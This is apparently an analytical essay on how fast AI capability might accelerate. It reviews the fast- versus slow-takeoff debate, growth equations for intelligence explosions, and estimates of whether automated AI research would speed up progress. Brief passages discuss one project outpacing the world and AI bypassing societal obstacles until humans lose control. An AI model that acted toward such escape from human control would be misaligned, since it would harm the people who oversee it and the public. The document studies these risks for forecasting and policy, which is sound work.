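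The argument therefore depends on a further premise, that the slightly worse system would have almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky rejects this, pointing out that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. A small gain in ability can make a large difference to results when a task has many parts. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. If a system's success rate on each step rises from 70 to 95 per cent, the share of jobs it finishes rises from about 3 to about 60 per cent.

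Gradualists reply that people rarely have to hand over the whole job at once. They can use the weaker system for the steps it does well and correct the rest, so it has some value long before it can work alone. This is a good answer for most commercial work, but it is less convincing for work that people cannot easily check or divide up.

Yudkowsky's main example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano considers this the best argument for a fast takeoff but still thinks it weak. Evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, so there was no pressure for chimpanzees to become even moderately good at it. AI developers aim for usefulness, so their equivalent of a chimpanzee would be much more useful than a real one. AI Impacts adds that humans may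 owe their success less to individual brainpower than to language and other ways of sharing knowledge.

Yudkowsky answers that evolution's aims don't matter, because a modest change to an ape's brain still produced a mind that could eventually build spacecraft. He argues that such changes exist whether or not anyone is looking for them, so developers may find one before their less general systems have had time to transform the economy. The human case does show that such a leap is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely one is in AI, where developers can test and sell every intermediate system.

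The other threshold is that of a chain reaction. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new splittings that each one causes. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, it dies out within 10,000 rounds at a factor of 0.999 but grows to about 22 million neutrons at a factor of 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold, with little visible difference between the systems just below and just above it.

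Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He adds that the economy already contains such a feedback loop, since better technology raises output, which pays for better technology. Growth can also be slow in the reactor example. If each round multiplies the number of neutrons by 1.001, doubling takes about 693 rounds, so growth just past the threshold is sudden only if each round is very short or the factor keeps rising.

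Christiano also assumes that people will put the weaker systems to work early. He argues that if a company would raise a given sum to train a system that could take over the world, an investor would have paid half as much six months earlier for one that could merely transform it. Yudkowsky thinks this overlooks how slowly societies adopt new technology. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and almost all the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. He expects the world economy to stay on trend until an AI can bypass those obstacles, at which point humans may lose control altogether. If he is right, Christiano's economic test would give no warning of that loss of control.

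The historical record favours Christiano, though not decisively. AI Impacts finds that large jumps are rare and is unconvinced by the arguments that AI is an exception, but it regards the question as open. It also rejects the idea that copying alone would cause a jump. A developer can put a new audio player on millions of machines overnight, but each copy only replaces a slightly worse player. A million copies of an AI system would cause a sudden change only if the system were already far better than whatever it replaced.

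Nuclear weapons are the biggest exception, as Christiano concedes. Grace lists several features that may explain the jump: a newly discovered source of energy, a sudden and enormous investment, a late realisation that such weapons were possible, and a mechanism with a threshold. AI may also have a threshold. But for years companies have known that general AI would be valuable and have been increasing their spending on it, which makes a similar surprise less likely.

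Reducing Suffering's *AGI continues default trends* draws a related contrast between inventions that rest on a few simple principles, such as aircraft and nuclear weapons, and systems with many interacting parts. Neither the world economy nor computer capability has ever made a leap like that of aircraft. If an economy has 100 equally important parts and one of them grows tenfold, total output rises by only 9 per cent. Yudkowsky would answer that general intelligence can improve many parts at once, so it is not just one of the hundred.

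### Whether one project could outrun the world

Hanson's own model ends in an economic boom, but he doubts a different kind of sharpness, in which a single project leaves everyone else behind. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser excerpts, he describes a small team with tiny resources that finds a major improvement in AI design and applies it to its own system, which helps the team find several more. Before long the team and its AI are better at innovation, or at theft, than the rest of the world put together. Hanson asks how this could happen when the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to innovate.

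Bostrom's answer rests on an equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles and the difficulty halves, improvement is four times as fast. Bostrom expects effort to rise as human-level AI attracts money and attention, and to rise faster after the "crossover", when most of a system's further improvement comes from its own actions. The crossover is close to a takeover threshold for a single project, but it counts only the system's own work, not the work of machines in general.

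A project may need to supply a very large share of its own inputs before the feedback matters. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google. If Google's staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches and the company makes search 10 per cent faster, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, which barely speeds up the next improvement. The guide doubts Bostrom's argument for this reason. Many technologies attract more effort as they become promising but never rival the rest of the world.

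Yudkowsky replies that AI differs from other technologies because its owners could make a working mind a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips. But the reading guide's discussion and AI Impacts both point out that if extra chips are cheap and useful, developers will probably have bought most of them already. Yudkowsky also cites AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure program from the AI company DeepMind, which surprised specialists because one company had learned to combine many techniques that others had only separately. AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that a single team can leap ahead in one field, but getting ahead of the rest of the world in every field would take much more.

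*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* criticizes Hanson's reliance on long-run growth trends. It argues that to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth, you would work out what the explosion does, not extend a graph of economic growth. The point is fair, but Hanson is also asking about a mechanism, namely how one project could match all its rivals combined, and the answer depends heavily on the project's size. A team with a millionth of the world's capacity for AI research would have to become about a million times as productive as its rivals, while a company with a tenth of that capacity would need to become only nine times as productive. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger against a small team in a basement than against one of the largest AI companies.

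### The systems of 2025 and 2026

So far, AI has mostly developed as the gradualists expected. The systems of 2025 and 2026 had visible predecessors that people were already paying to use, and several companies released comparable ones within months of each other. No small team has suddenly overtaken everyone else. Scores on particular tests have sometimes jumped, but this can happen even when ability improves gradually if a test only counts complete solutions. The Atlantic speed record jumped for the same reason, because planes had been improving for years before one could cross the whole ocean.

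The same systems are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's position than this suggests, because he never denied that there would be precursors. In 2021 he described language models as learning enormous numbers of shallow patterns, and he expected something more deeply general to come later, perhaps with little warning. Someone with that view can regard every system released since as another precursor. That protects the view from refutation, but it also means that years of fairly continuous progress should count somewhat against it. Yudkowsky's more recent case also depends less on a sudden jump. Critics of his 2025 book with Nate Soares objected that AI usually takes years to go from barely managing a task to far surpassing people at it. Defenders replied that there is still a great deal of room above the human level.

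World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so the economic half of Christiano's prediction remains untested. Growth has stayed near its old trend, as Yudkowsky expected, but this would also happen early in a slow takeoff. The comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* suggests watching the revenue of general AI systems. If it reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI transforms the economy, a slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the takeoff could be slow or fast. In late 2026, this revenue is still far below the trillions.

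Rapid progress in AI could make the takeoff fast by Christiano's test. Output can double over four years first only if companies have time to adopt less capable systems throughout the economy. If superintelligence were three years away, there would be no time for a four-year doubling, even if each new system were only slightly better than the one before.

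## Exponential, faster than exponential and infinite growth

World output could speed up from its present pace to Christiano's one-year doubling only by growing faster than exponentially for a while. Modellers usually describe such an acceleration with an equation in which the speed of progress depends on the current level:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the capability of AI by some numerical measure, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the initial pace. The growth exponent, p, determines how much greater capability speeds up further progress. When A doubles, its rate of increase rises by 41 per cent if p is 0.5, doubles if p is 1, and nearly triples if p is 1.5.

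### Three exponents compared

If A starts at 1, the solution for any p other than 1 is

A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

When p is 1, the solution is A(t) = e^(kt), which is exponential growth. If p is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and A eventually falls behind exponential growth. If p is above 1, the bracket shrinks and the outer exponent is negative, so A becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at time 1/((p − 1)k).

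Setting k at 0.693 a year makes A double every year when p is 1, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The three curves start at the same level and the same speed.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 56 |
| 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | about 1,100 |
| About 2.9 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

The difference lies in how the doubling time changes. With p at 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.85 years and each later one takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2.9 years. With p at 0.5, the first doubling takes 1.2 years and each later one takes 41 per cent longer than the one before. Growth is linear at p = 0 and slower than linear when p is negative, because each gain then makes the next one harder.

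Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising, and singular if the growing quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. In this equation, any p above 1 produces both. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised to find that an exponent of 2 was enough for a singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then showed that any exponent above 1 is enough, though the singularity comes later the closer the exponent is to 1. At the pace used in the table, A becomes infinite after 1.4 years if p is 2, after 14 years if p is 1.1, and after 144 years if p is 1.01.

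An exponent of 1.01 is very hard to tell from an exponent of 1. After ten years, A is about 1,000 with an exponent of 1 and about 1,300 with an exponent of 1.01, although only the second curve reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that measurements of AI capability are too rough to predict the outcome if the true exponent is near 1.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

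Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asks whether singular growth follows from acceleration itself or only from the choice of a power of A. He replaces kA^p with any function f(A) that stays positive. Climbing a small distance dA at speed f(A) takes a time of dA/f(A), just as driving one kilometre at 50 kilometres an hour takes a fiftieth of an hour. The time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

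T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If T is finite, growth is singular. If T is infinite, A may pass every level eventually, but it is finite on every date.

Growth can be faster than exponential without producing a singularity. If dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A itself grows exponentially, so log A and A are both finite on every date, and T is infinite. A is a double exponential, meaning an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially.

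If A starts at 1, this equation produces no growth, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Moravec therefore used A(1 + log A). With k at 0.693 as before, A reaches 2.7 after one year, 20 after two and about 1,100 after three. At two and a half years it is 105, nearly twice the level of the curve with p at 1.5, even though that curve becomes infinite less than five months later. A higher level at a given date therefore does not show that a curve will become infinite.

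Kurzweil preferred this kind of growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he first assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, which gives ordinary exponential growth. He then got double exponential growth either by letting the resources that society devotes to computing grow exponentially too, or by adding a network effect, so that knowledge W grows at the rate W + W log W. He reasoned that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value is proportional to n log n. He thought the data fit this, since computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century and every year by the time he wrote. He ruled out exponents above 1 mainly because he found it hard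 to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy.

Sandberg questions the first derivation because he sees no clear reason why computing resources should grow at a fixed exponential rate instead of faster as knowledge increases. If they rose with even a small power of knowledge, Kurzweil's own equation would have an exponent above 1 and become singular. Kurzweil's argument from finite resources is also weaker than it looks, because a double exponential exceeds any finite resource too. In the example above, A passes 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, within eight years. Both curves must eventually fail because resources are finite, but that is no reason to prefer either as a description of the years before then.

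Ord gives a similar argument for A log A. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from one another's work. Together they would then raise A at a rate proportional to A log A. But Ord concedes that this class of growth is narrow. Squaring the logarithm produces a singularity again, as Moravec had found, and growth would also fall outside this class if ideas became harder to find or researchers duplicated one another's work.

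### Two early models of machine researchers

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 that began modern AI research, modelled a community of computer scientists made up of people and machines. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used c for the size of the community, with the human part equal to 1, x for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for yearly spending on machine researchers. He assumed that

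dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = 0.1733c

According to the first equation, the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, computing gets cheaper in proportion to the size of the community. The constant 0.1733 makes the price of computing halve every four years when only people are doing the research. Together the equations give

dc/dt = 0.0866(c² − 1) + R

Once machines greatly outnumber people, the c² term dominates, so the community grows roughly as it would with p = 2. Solomonoff calculated that the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, meaning a year's spending would buy enough machines, at the starting price, to match the whole human community. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, which is less than five times as long as when R is 1.

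Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, built a model in which each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers also add knowledge, in proportion to their speed, then

dV/dt = V + V²

where the first term comes from people and the second from machines. While V is small, growth looks like an ordinary exponential. The machines' share of the research is V/(1 + V), so the takeover threshold comes when V passes 1.

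If human researchers alone would double computer speed every two years, the model runs as follows:

1. About thirteen years before the singularity, machines do 1 per cent of the research, and progress is almost exactly at its human pace.
2. Two years before the singularity, they do half of it, and the percentage growth rate is twice the human one.
3. During the last two years, V goes from 1 to infinity.

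In this model, a sharp break does follow the takeover threshold, within a single doubling time at the old human pace. But Moravec thought the model's underlying assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing body of knowledge takes more and more computation. When he tried weaker links between knowledge and speed, several still produced a singularity. It disappeared only when speed was merely proportional to knowledge.

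The programmer Hal Finney objected to equations of this kind in an email that Hanson (1999) quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec*. He thought that the growth of knowledge could not stay proportional to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating more computers and people would become less efficient. His objection is to the size of the exponent, which is above 1 only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

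### Why the length of each round matters

AI systems improve in rounds. Each system helps to design and train its successor, which can contribute to the next round only once it exists. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time", borrowing the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

A fixed generation time rules out singular growth. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at the rate A² a year, it becomes infinite after one year. If it instead rises by A² at the end of each one-year round, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million at the end of the fifth year. A is still finite after any number of years, because there have been only finitely many rounds and each added a finite amount. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

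A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that when growth comes in rounds, it is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum;
- A rises without limit as the rounds go on.

Suppose the first round takes a year and the nth generation of machines works n times as fast as the first. The rounds then take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4... years. The first thousand take about seven and a half years. The total time grows without limit as more rounds are added, so there is no singularity, however much A gains in each round. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16... years, and all of them together take about 1.6 years. A then becomes infinite within that time, even if it gains only one point per round.

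Doubling times can keep shrinking without A ever becoming infinite. Suppose every round takes a year, and A grows 2-fold in the first, 4-fold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. The average doubling time falls from twelve months to six, then three, then one and a half, and keeps falling towards zero, yet A is finite after every round. Shrinking doubling times are evidence of super-exponential growth, but a process that goes in rounds can become singular only if its generation times shrink.

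Ord similarly concludes that a rising growth rate does not necessarily lead to a singularity. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would multiply about 310-fold in a year but would still be finite in every later month. Many readers of the economic models would nevertheless conclude from the first three months that it was heading for a singularity.

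Ord uses a simplified version of Solomonoff's model to show what shrinking generation times do. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so they then work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

and computer speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. It passes a million times its starting level only two minutes before then.

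Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need that long to make new chips. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, which brings speed to 16 after three years and nine months. The fifth also takes three months, so speed is 32 at the end of year four instead of infinite. It then doubles four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase, and reaches 512 at the end of year five.

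Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines can take decades, and improving the initial training of an AI model takes months. Rewriting the software around a model, such as its instructions for breaking up a task, may take seconds. But a system that only rewrites this software soon runs out of improvements if the model stays the same, so the fast improvements depend on slower ones.

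This is a strong argument against literal infinity but a much weaker guide to how abrupt an explosion would be, which depends on the minimum doubling time. If that minimum is one day, speed in the same example would be about 2,000 at the end of year four and would pass a million about nine days later, so the difference from a true singularity would matter little to most people living through it.

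### Infinities that come from the measure

Researchers don't agree on what A should measure. Intelligence has no accepted unit, and even a narrow skill can be measured on several scales. Chess players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent, which double roughly every two and a half years.

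Whether growth is super-exponential can therefore depend on the scale used to measure it. If A grows double-exponentially, for example, its logarithm grows only exponentially. Singular growth depends less on the scale, because when A becomes infinite, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. Ord shows that the threshold for a singularity is the same for any two measures if neither can rise without limit unless the other does too.

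However, the two measures may not be related in this way. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake on 10 per cent of its steps, and its developers cut this error rate by one percentage point every year. At first it makes one mistake every 10 steps on average. After five years it makes one every 20, after eight years one every 50, and after nine years one every 100. After ten years the error rate is zero and the average distance between failures is infinite. This distance follows exactly the curve that p = 2 produces, although reliability only improved by the same amount every year until it reached 100 per cent.

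Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that, unlike the one at the centre, it came from the choice of coordinates. Ord thinks several popular measures of AI could likewise produce infinities that come from the choice of measure. An AI with an infinite time horizon (the research organisation METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete half the time) would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR uses, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Infinite efficiency would have a similar limitation, because unlimited computing power would solve many problems but might not help much in fields where nobody can check automatically whether an answer is good.

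### Where the curve stops

Like most people who build such models, Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down as the date approached. He thought his model's weakest assumption was that the price of computing would keep falling. New technologies in sight could sustain the fall for some time, but beyond those he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past". He still expected the scientific community's effective size to grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years before his equations reached infinity.

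Some economists instead reject models that reach infinity. Sandberg describes an argument by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen that only p = 1 is plausible for the growth of knowledge. If p is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at some future date. If p is below 1, knowledge was zero at some past date, which for the first curve in the table was 2.9 years before the start. Sandberg replies that a simplified model need not hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, but it is accurate away from them. He is surely right, because the same standard would rule out an exponential model of bacteria growing in a dish, which eventually run out of room.

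The date of a singularity does not show how high A will be when the model fails. If A starts at 0 and grows at the rate e^A a year, it becomes infinite after one year, but is only about 17 one second before then. Its growth could therefore level off before anything remarkable had happened. If p is 1.5, however, A passes 1,000 about a month before its singularity, so the model could be badly wrong about the last few weeks and still have predicted an enormous change.

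Ord expects growth to meet at least two limits before it becomes infinite, the minimum generation time and a maximum level of capability. The laws of physics might set that maximum, but it could be much lower if silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data reach their own limits first. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels of capability.

If each round improves A by a fixed percentage, the two limits produce four phases:

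1. Human researchers drive progress, and A grows exponentially at the pace they set.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall. The percentage growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor, and A grows exponentially again at a much faster, machine-driven pace.
4. A approaches its ceiling, and growth slows until the curve is flat.

In the simplified Solomonoff model with a three-month floor, human researchers might double computer speed every two years in the first phase. The second phase ends less than four years after AI researchers take over, and the third brings 16-fold growth a year. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, speed would reach it towards the end of year eight, or somewhat later because growth would slow on the way.

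The third phase depends on each round bringing the same percentage gain. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear once generation times stopped falling. If each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would remain super-exponential even after that point. Ord finds a fixed percentage plausible, but nobody has observed enough rounds of AI-driven research to know.

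Faster progress could be dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve stayed the same. If AI made research ten times as fast and had no other effect, a year would bring progress that would take humans a decade, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. Ord suggests that regulators might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

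## The feedback argument for a sharp acceleration

The case for a growth exponent above 1 in AI research goes back to a 1965 paragraph by I. J. Good, which *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes as its starting point. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

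### Good's argument in four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. Machines come to match people at designing machines.
2. A better designer makes a better machine, which is itself a better designer.
3. The gains do not shrink too fast from one generation to the next.
4. Nothing else stops the loop.

Good argued only for the first two, though he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come. His machine is also more powerful than the argument needs. A machine that matched its designers could start the loop if it worked faster or more cheaply than they do.

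The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and builds a successor that scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before, the scores run 115, 117.5, 118.75 and so on, and never reach 120. If every gain is 10 points, ability rises steadily forever. If each gain is 10% larger than the one before, the fiftieth generation adds more than 1,000 points. The first two premises hold in all three cases, but only the third case looks like an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks an explosion requires the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

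Shortages of compute, tasks that machines cannot do and slow training runs all bear on the fourth premise.

### Copying the researchers

Good wrote about a single machine, but today's AI systems are software. A company that has trained an AI system that can do competent research can run as many copies of it as its chips allow.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large a workforce of AI researchers could be. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). On a test of AI research tasks, AI systems produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives a workforce of 20 million, though they allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.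 By comparison, the leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

This calculation assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as present systems do. It also treats every copy as a full researcher, which can lead to odd conclusions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that if headcount can always make up for talent, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. Twenty million copies of a mediocre researcher might likewise produce many routine results but few important ideas.

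Copying by itself enlarges the automated workforce only once. A feedback loop requires the workforce to keep growing, and on a fixed stock of chips it can grow only if better software lets the same chips do more research. Chan and colleagues calculate that even the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge an automated workforce 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

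### The condition for acceleration

Economists who study innovation often use an equation of this form:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

For AI research, A is the quality of the software and L is the amount of research labour. The other three symbols are constants:

- δ sets the overall pace.
- λ is the gain from more labour. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another.
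- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain halves each time A doubles.

While people do the research, L depends on how many of them companies hire. After full automation it depends on the software. If C is the fixed stock of compute and A measures how much research each unit of compute can do, then L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

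dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 when λ is greater than β, which is the same as the returns to research, r = λ/β, being above 1. Extra chips make progress start faster by raising k, but they don't change p, so they cannot turn a slowing process into an accelerating one.

Each doubling of A doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is 0.6, the growth rate rises by 7 per cent per doubling when β is 0.5, and falls by 13 per cent when β is 0.8.

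The returns to research, r, could be well above 1 today without any explosion, because the feedback loop is incomplete. Better software does not yet produce proportionally more researchers, so even an r of 3 would be compatible with the ordinary exponential progress of recent years. We can therefore estimate r before full automation from how much progress has followed each increase in the number of human researchers.

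### What past research suggests about r

If software improves at a steady percentage rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the work. L^λ then rises exactly as fast as A^β, so A doubles r = λ/β times each time L doubles. For example, if research effort doubles every year and software quality doubles every eight months, r is 1.5.

In 2025, Eth and Davidson compared doublings in this way to ask whether, once AI R&D was fully automated, the automated workforce would grow fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of research. Their values for r, which Tadepalli lists alongside later estimates, range from 1 to 4. Progress would continue at its old rate if r were 1 and accelerate if r were higher.

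Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort, and existing estimates of software progress as the output. Their central values lie between about 1.2 and 1.9. For reinforcement learning, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which includes both progress that quickly dies out and extremely fast acceleration. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

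Counting a field's papers misses the work it borrows from other fields. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses residual connections, a technique inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the effort that went into that technique. Ho and Whitfill think this may make their estimates too low. If effort across research more widely grew more slowly than in the fields they counted, the same progress came from fewer doublings of effort.

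Their other method, which uses OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025, suggests less explosive growth. The company's staff doubled about 1.23 times a year and its spending on compute about 1.88 times, while software efficiency doubled about 1.59 times. Ho and Whitfill give compute about two-thirds of the weight, so the combined input doubled about 1.66 times a year. This makes r 1.59/1.66, or about 0.96. If staff were the only input, r would be about 1.29. Whether r is above or below the threshold of 1 can therefore depend on what counts as research effort. Progress may also depend on compute for experiments, which automation does not supply. A simple adjustment for this by Ho and Whitfill cuts all their paper-based estimates to about a third of their original values, which puts them below 1.

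Tadepalli argues that most estimates also use the wrong kind of efficiency. They measure the fall in compute needed to train a system to a given level, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run each system. Tadepalli relies mainly on the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, which implies that running efficiency more than triples each year. Because that figure comes from a few models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates of training efficiency and finds that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so r is barely above 1.

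| Estimate | What it covers | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

The last row comes from a 2024 study that Tadepalli includes in the comparison. The ranges are not all of the same statistical kind. Four of the five central values are above 1, which gives some support to the third premise. But the estimates share methods and in some cases data, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. All but one of the ranges also include 1.

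Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, and 49 per cent of them produced a software intelligence explosion. An explosion required r to be above 1 and AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and the first condition failed more often. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model together.

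### A tenfold pace in seventeen months

A value of r only slightly above 1 could still lead to a long, gentle acceleration. Chan and 21 co-authors, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated in September 2026 how quickly progress might speed up at Ho and Whitfill's values. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 31 per cent. The calculation then runs as follows:

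1. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time of training efficiency from software improvements alone.
2. Each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months.
3. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about eight and a half doublings. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

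A year of software progress at the present pace would then take about five weeks. The paper assumes that AI has already fully automated AI R&D, that the workforce grows in proportion to A, that λ and β stay the same, and that no other bottleneck appears. It describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. Eth and Davidson are among the co-authors, so the paper partly restates their earlier case and does not separately confirm it.

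The result is very sensitive to r. If β stays at 1.01 but r is Tadepalli's 1.07 instead of about 1.39, the growth rate takes about seven years to rise tenfold. If r is 0.96, it never rises tenfold.

It also depends on λ and β separately, which are harder to estimate than their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the usual view that researchers get in one another's way. Tadepalli's version of the equation does not allow λ above 1. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged but delays the tenfold pace from about 17 months to about 32.

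The 17-month figure also falls close to the point where the model fails. If doubling times kept shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, less than two months after the pace reaches tenfold. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit, and that economists have tested them mostly on quantities growing by a few per cent a year.

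The estimate is too slow because it makes the simplifying assumption that the first doubling takes as long as it does with today's human researchers. Full automation would suddenly add the equivalent of millions more researchers, which could shorten every later step.

If software progress becomes ten times faster, AI progress as a whole speeds up by less, because AI also improves through growth in compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden's follow-up to Eth and Davidson's paper, attributes half of recent AI progress to compute and half to software, and its simulations hold compute constant. Under those assumptions, software progress has to double its usual speed just to keep AI improving at the recent overall rate, and software progress at ten times its usual speed would improve AI at five times that rate.

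### When ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis is unlikely without much stronger evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Riley Harris has summarised, he argues that research gets harder because people make the easiest discoveries first. His main example is computer chips, which kept improving at about the same rate between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry put more and more people and money into research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the field fell eighteen-fold over that period.

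Thorstad uses this against Bostrom, who argued from the history of hardware that roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every eighteen months. If that were true, β would be zero, and any automated workforce that grew with A would speed up progress. Thorstad is right that effort was not constant, so Bostrom's argument fails as stated.

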